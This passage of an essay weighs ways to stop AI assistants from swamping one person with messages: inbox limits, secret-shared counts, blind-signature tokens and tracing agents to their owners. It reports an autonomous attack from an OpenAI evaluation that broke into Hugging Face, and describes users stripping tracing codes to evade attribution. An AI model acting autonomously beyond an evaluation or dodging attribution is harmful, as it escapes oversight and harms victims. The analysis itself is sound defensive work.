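An inbox limit is the simplest to prove. The receptionist's mail provider counts messages from people she has never written to, delivers the first 50 each day and holds the rest. The proof requires no assumptions about the senders, so it covers assistants, bots and people who type their own messages. But it covers only one channel, so the composition failure recurs across her own accounts. If she has six accounts with a limit of 50 each, 300 of these messages can reach her in a day.

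A pile-on can also crowd out messages she wants. If 5,001 strangers write and the provider picks 50 at random, a hospital contacting her for the first time has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. Grouping similar messages would be better than holding them all. The provider could then tell her in one line that 4,200 people had written about the dog, and show her a few examples. It can prove how many items it shows her, but it can't prove that it grouped the messages correctly, and a real threat could be hidden in a group. It should therefore run a threat classifier on every message first, though the classifier will miss some threats.

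Platforms can also curb pile-ons. After the hate raids, Twitch let streamers require viewers to verify a phone number before chatting, with a maximum of five accounts per number. This makes it harder for one attacker to pose as a crowd, but it does little against 5,000 real people. Against a real crowd, a platform could limit notifications instead of posts. Everyone could still publish their opinion of the receptionist, but her phone would alert her to only a few posts. This protects criticism better than deleting replies, although she can still read everything if she goes looking.

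### A count that companies share

AI companies may be willing to limit the total number of messages their users send to one person but unwilling to reveal what those users are doing. A form of secret sharing can solve part of this problem. Suppose company A's users have sent the receptionist three messages and company B's users have sent her five. Each company splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of the sum, and sends one number to each of three independent servers.

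| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 41 | 87 | 75 | 203 | 03 |
| Company B | 12 | 60 | 33 | 105 | 05 |
| Total | 53 | 147 | 108 | 308 | 08 |

Each server publishes only its own total, and anyone can calculate from the three totals that she has received eight messages. No server can work out either company's count from the numbers it received, and all three would have to collude to do so. A real system would use much larger numbers. The servers would also need a label for each recipient, and anyone who could match the labels to names would learn who was under attack.

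Assistants can exceed a limit even when each one can check the total. If 5,000 assistants all check at the same moment and see a total of eight, they will all send. The receptionist's mail provider could prevent this by issuing 50 single-use digital tokens a day and rejecting any message from a stranger's assistant that arrives without one. With *blind signatures*, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, the provider can sign a token without seeing its serial number. When the token comes back with a message, the provider can check that it is genuine and unused, but can't tell which assistant obtained it.

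Every accepted message uses up a single-use token, and the provider signs only 50, so at most 50 messages can get through as long as nobody can forge a signature. Like the inbox limit, this limit applies at the recipient's end, but the assistant can find out before it writes whether there is room and tell its user straight away.

A company that expected complaints could ask its own employees to use up the tokens every morning. To prevent this, the issuer would have to check identities and limit each person to one token. The blind signature would still hide who sent each message, but the issuer would know who had asked to write to her.

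### Assistants that check before they write

A less demanding approach is for the receptionist's provider to publish a running count, which assistants check before they write. Once the count passes B, they stop sending messages automatically. Suppose all the assistants together send at most r messages a minute and the published count is never more than d minutes old. Then

total ≤ B + r·d.

With B = 50, r = 500 and d = 5, she could receive 2,550 messages. The bound also holds only if r is limited, which no assistant can guarantee through its own behaviour.

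If the assistant checks by searching for the receptionist's name and reading the comments, it will find thousands of examples of people criticising her. If agents do copy their peers, reading these could make the assistant more willing to join in, when the check was meant to restrain it. The check should therefore return only a number.

The assistant could also tell its user the number: "About 3,000 people have written to her today. Do you still want to send this?" The user still decides, and some people will probably choose not to send the message. The warning also gives him the knowledge that matters in Parfit's account. A log of it would provide the evidence that the Crown Prosecution Service expected to be missing. That evidence would be useful against someone like Naomi, but it would also count against Mohammed, and a government that wanted to punish protesters could ask for the logs.

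### Tracing agents to their owners

In 2026 an autonomous attack that began in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained it, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source. The companies discovered the connection only when their investigations came together. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why tracing is hard, and describes a way for investigators to link an attack to its source deliberately.

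An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive code where the agent will read it, such as the reference number RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply. When the agent passes the reply to its language model, the code appears in the AI company's logs beside the user's account. The investigator then gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs. Ten random letters and digits allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible codes, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

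To avoid being traced, a user can run software that removes or rewrites such codes before they reach the model. Chocron and colleagues counter this by hiding the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing the signal makes the agent worse at the task. They report that the method remains reliable against such attempts. It doesn't cover people who run a model on their own computer, because no AI company has a log of what that model reads.

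The agent also has to read something that the investigator controls. An assistant that sends the receptionist one complaint and ignores her reply is unlikely to do so unless it first visits a contact page that shows each visitor a different code. A match proves only that the account's AI read the code, not that the user asked for the message or saw it before it went out.

In the receptionist's case, tracing would produce the names of 5,000 people who each sent one lawful message. Tracing would be more useful if a dozen people had sent them all. The AI company could show which had happened without naming anyone, by reporting only how many accounts sent the messages. A regulator could then ask for names only if the messages came from a few accounts.

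Powerful people could also use such tracing to find out who is criticising them. A firm that receives an anonymous complaint about its accounts could put a code in its reply and try to have the sender identified. Chocron and colleagues therefore require AI companies to accept requests only from authorised investigators with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests, and keep a record for audit. These safeguards depend on trustworthy authorities, so they won't protect a journalist in a country where the police answer to the minister she is writing about.

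### Complaints that should arrive in large numbers

Suppose 5,000 parents discover that the same child car seat comes loose. Each asks an assistant to complain to the manufacturer, and the messages look much like the ones to the receptionist. The number of complaints is the most important information, because it shows that the fault is in the design. A limit of 50 complaints a day would help the manufacturer hide a dangerous product, and the same limit on letters to a minister would let the government ignore a large protest.

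Assistants can avoid some of this conflict by applying limits to addresses instead of people. Companies, regulators and government offices could publish addresses that accept unlimited messages, while limits apply to everyone's personal accounts. The assistants could then send all 5,000 complaints about the dog to the surgery's complaints address and none to the receptionist. Somebody would have to make sure that large organisations publish such an address and read the messages sent to it.

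When people have the same complaint, an assistant could offer to add its user's name to a joint letter. One letter with 5,000 signatures carries nearly the same information as 5,000 letters and takes far less time to read. A joint letter works for a protest about a dog, but less well for the car seats, because each parent may know something different about how the seat failed.

Small organisations are harder to fit into this scheme. At a veterinary surgery, the person who reads the complaints address is probably the receptionist.
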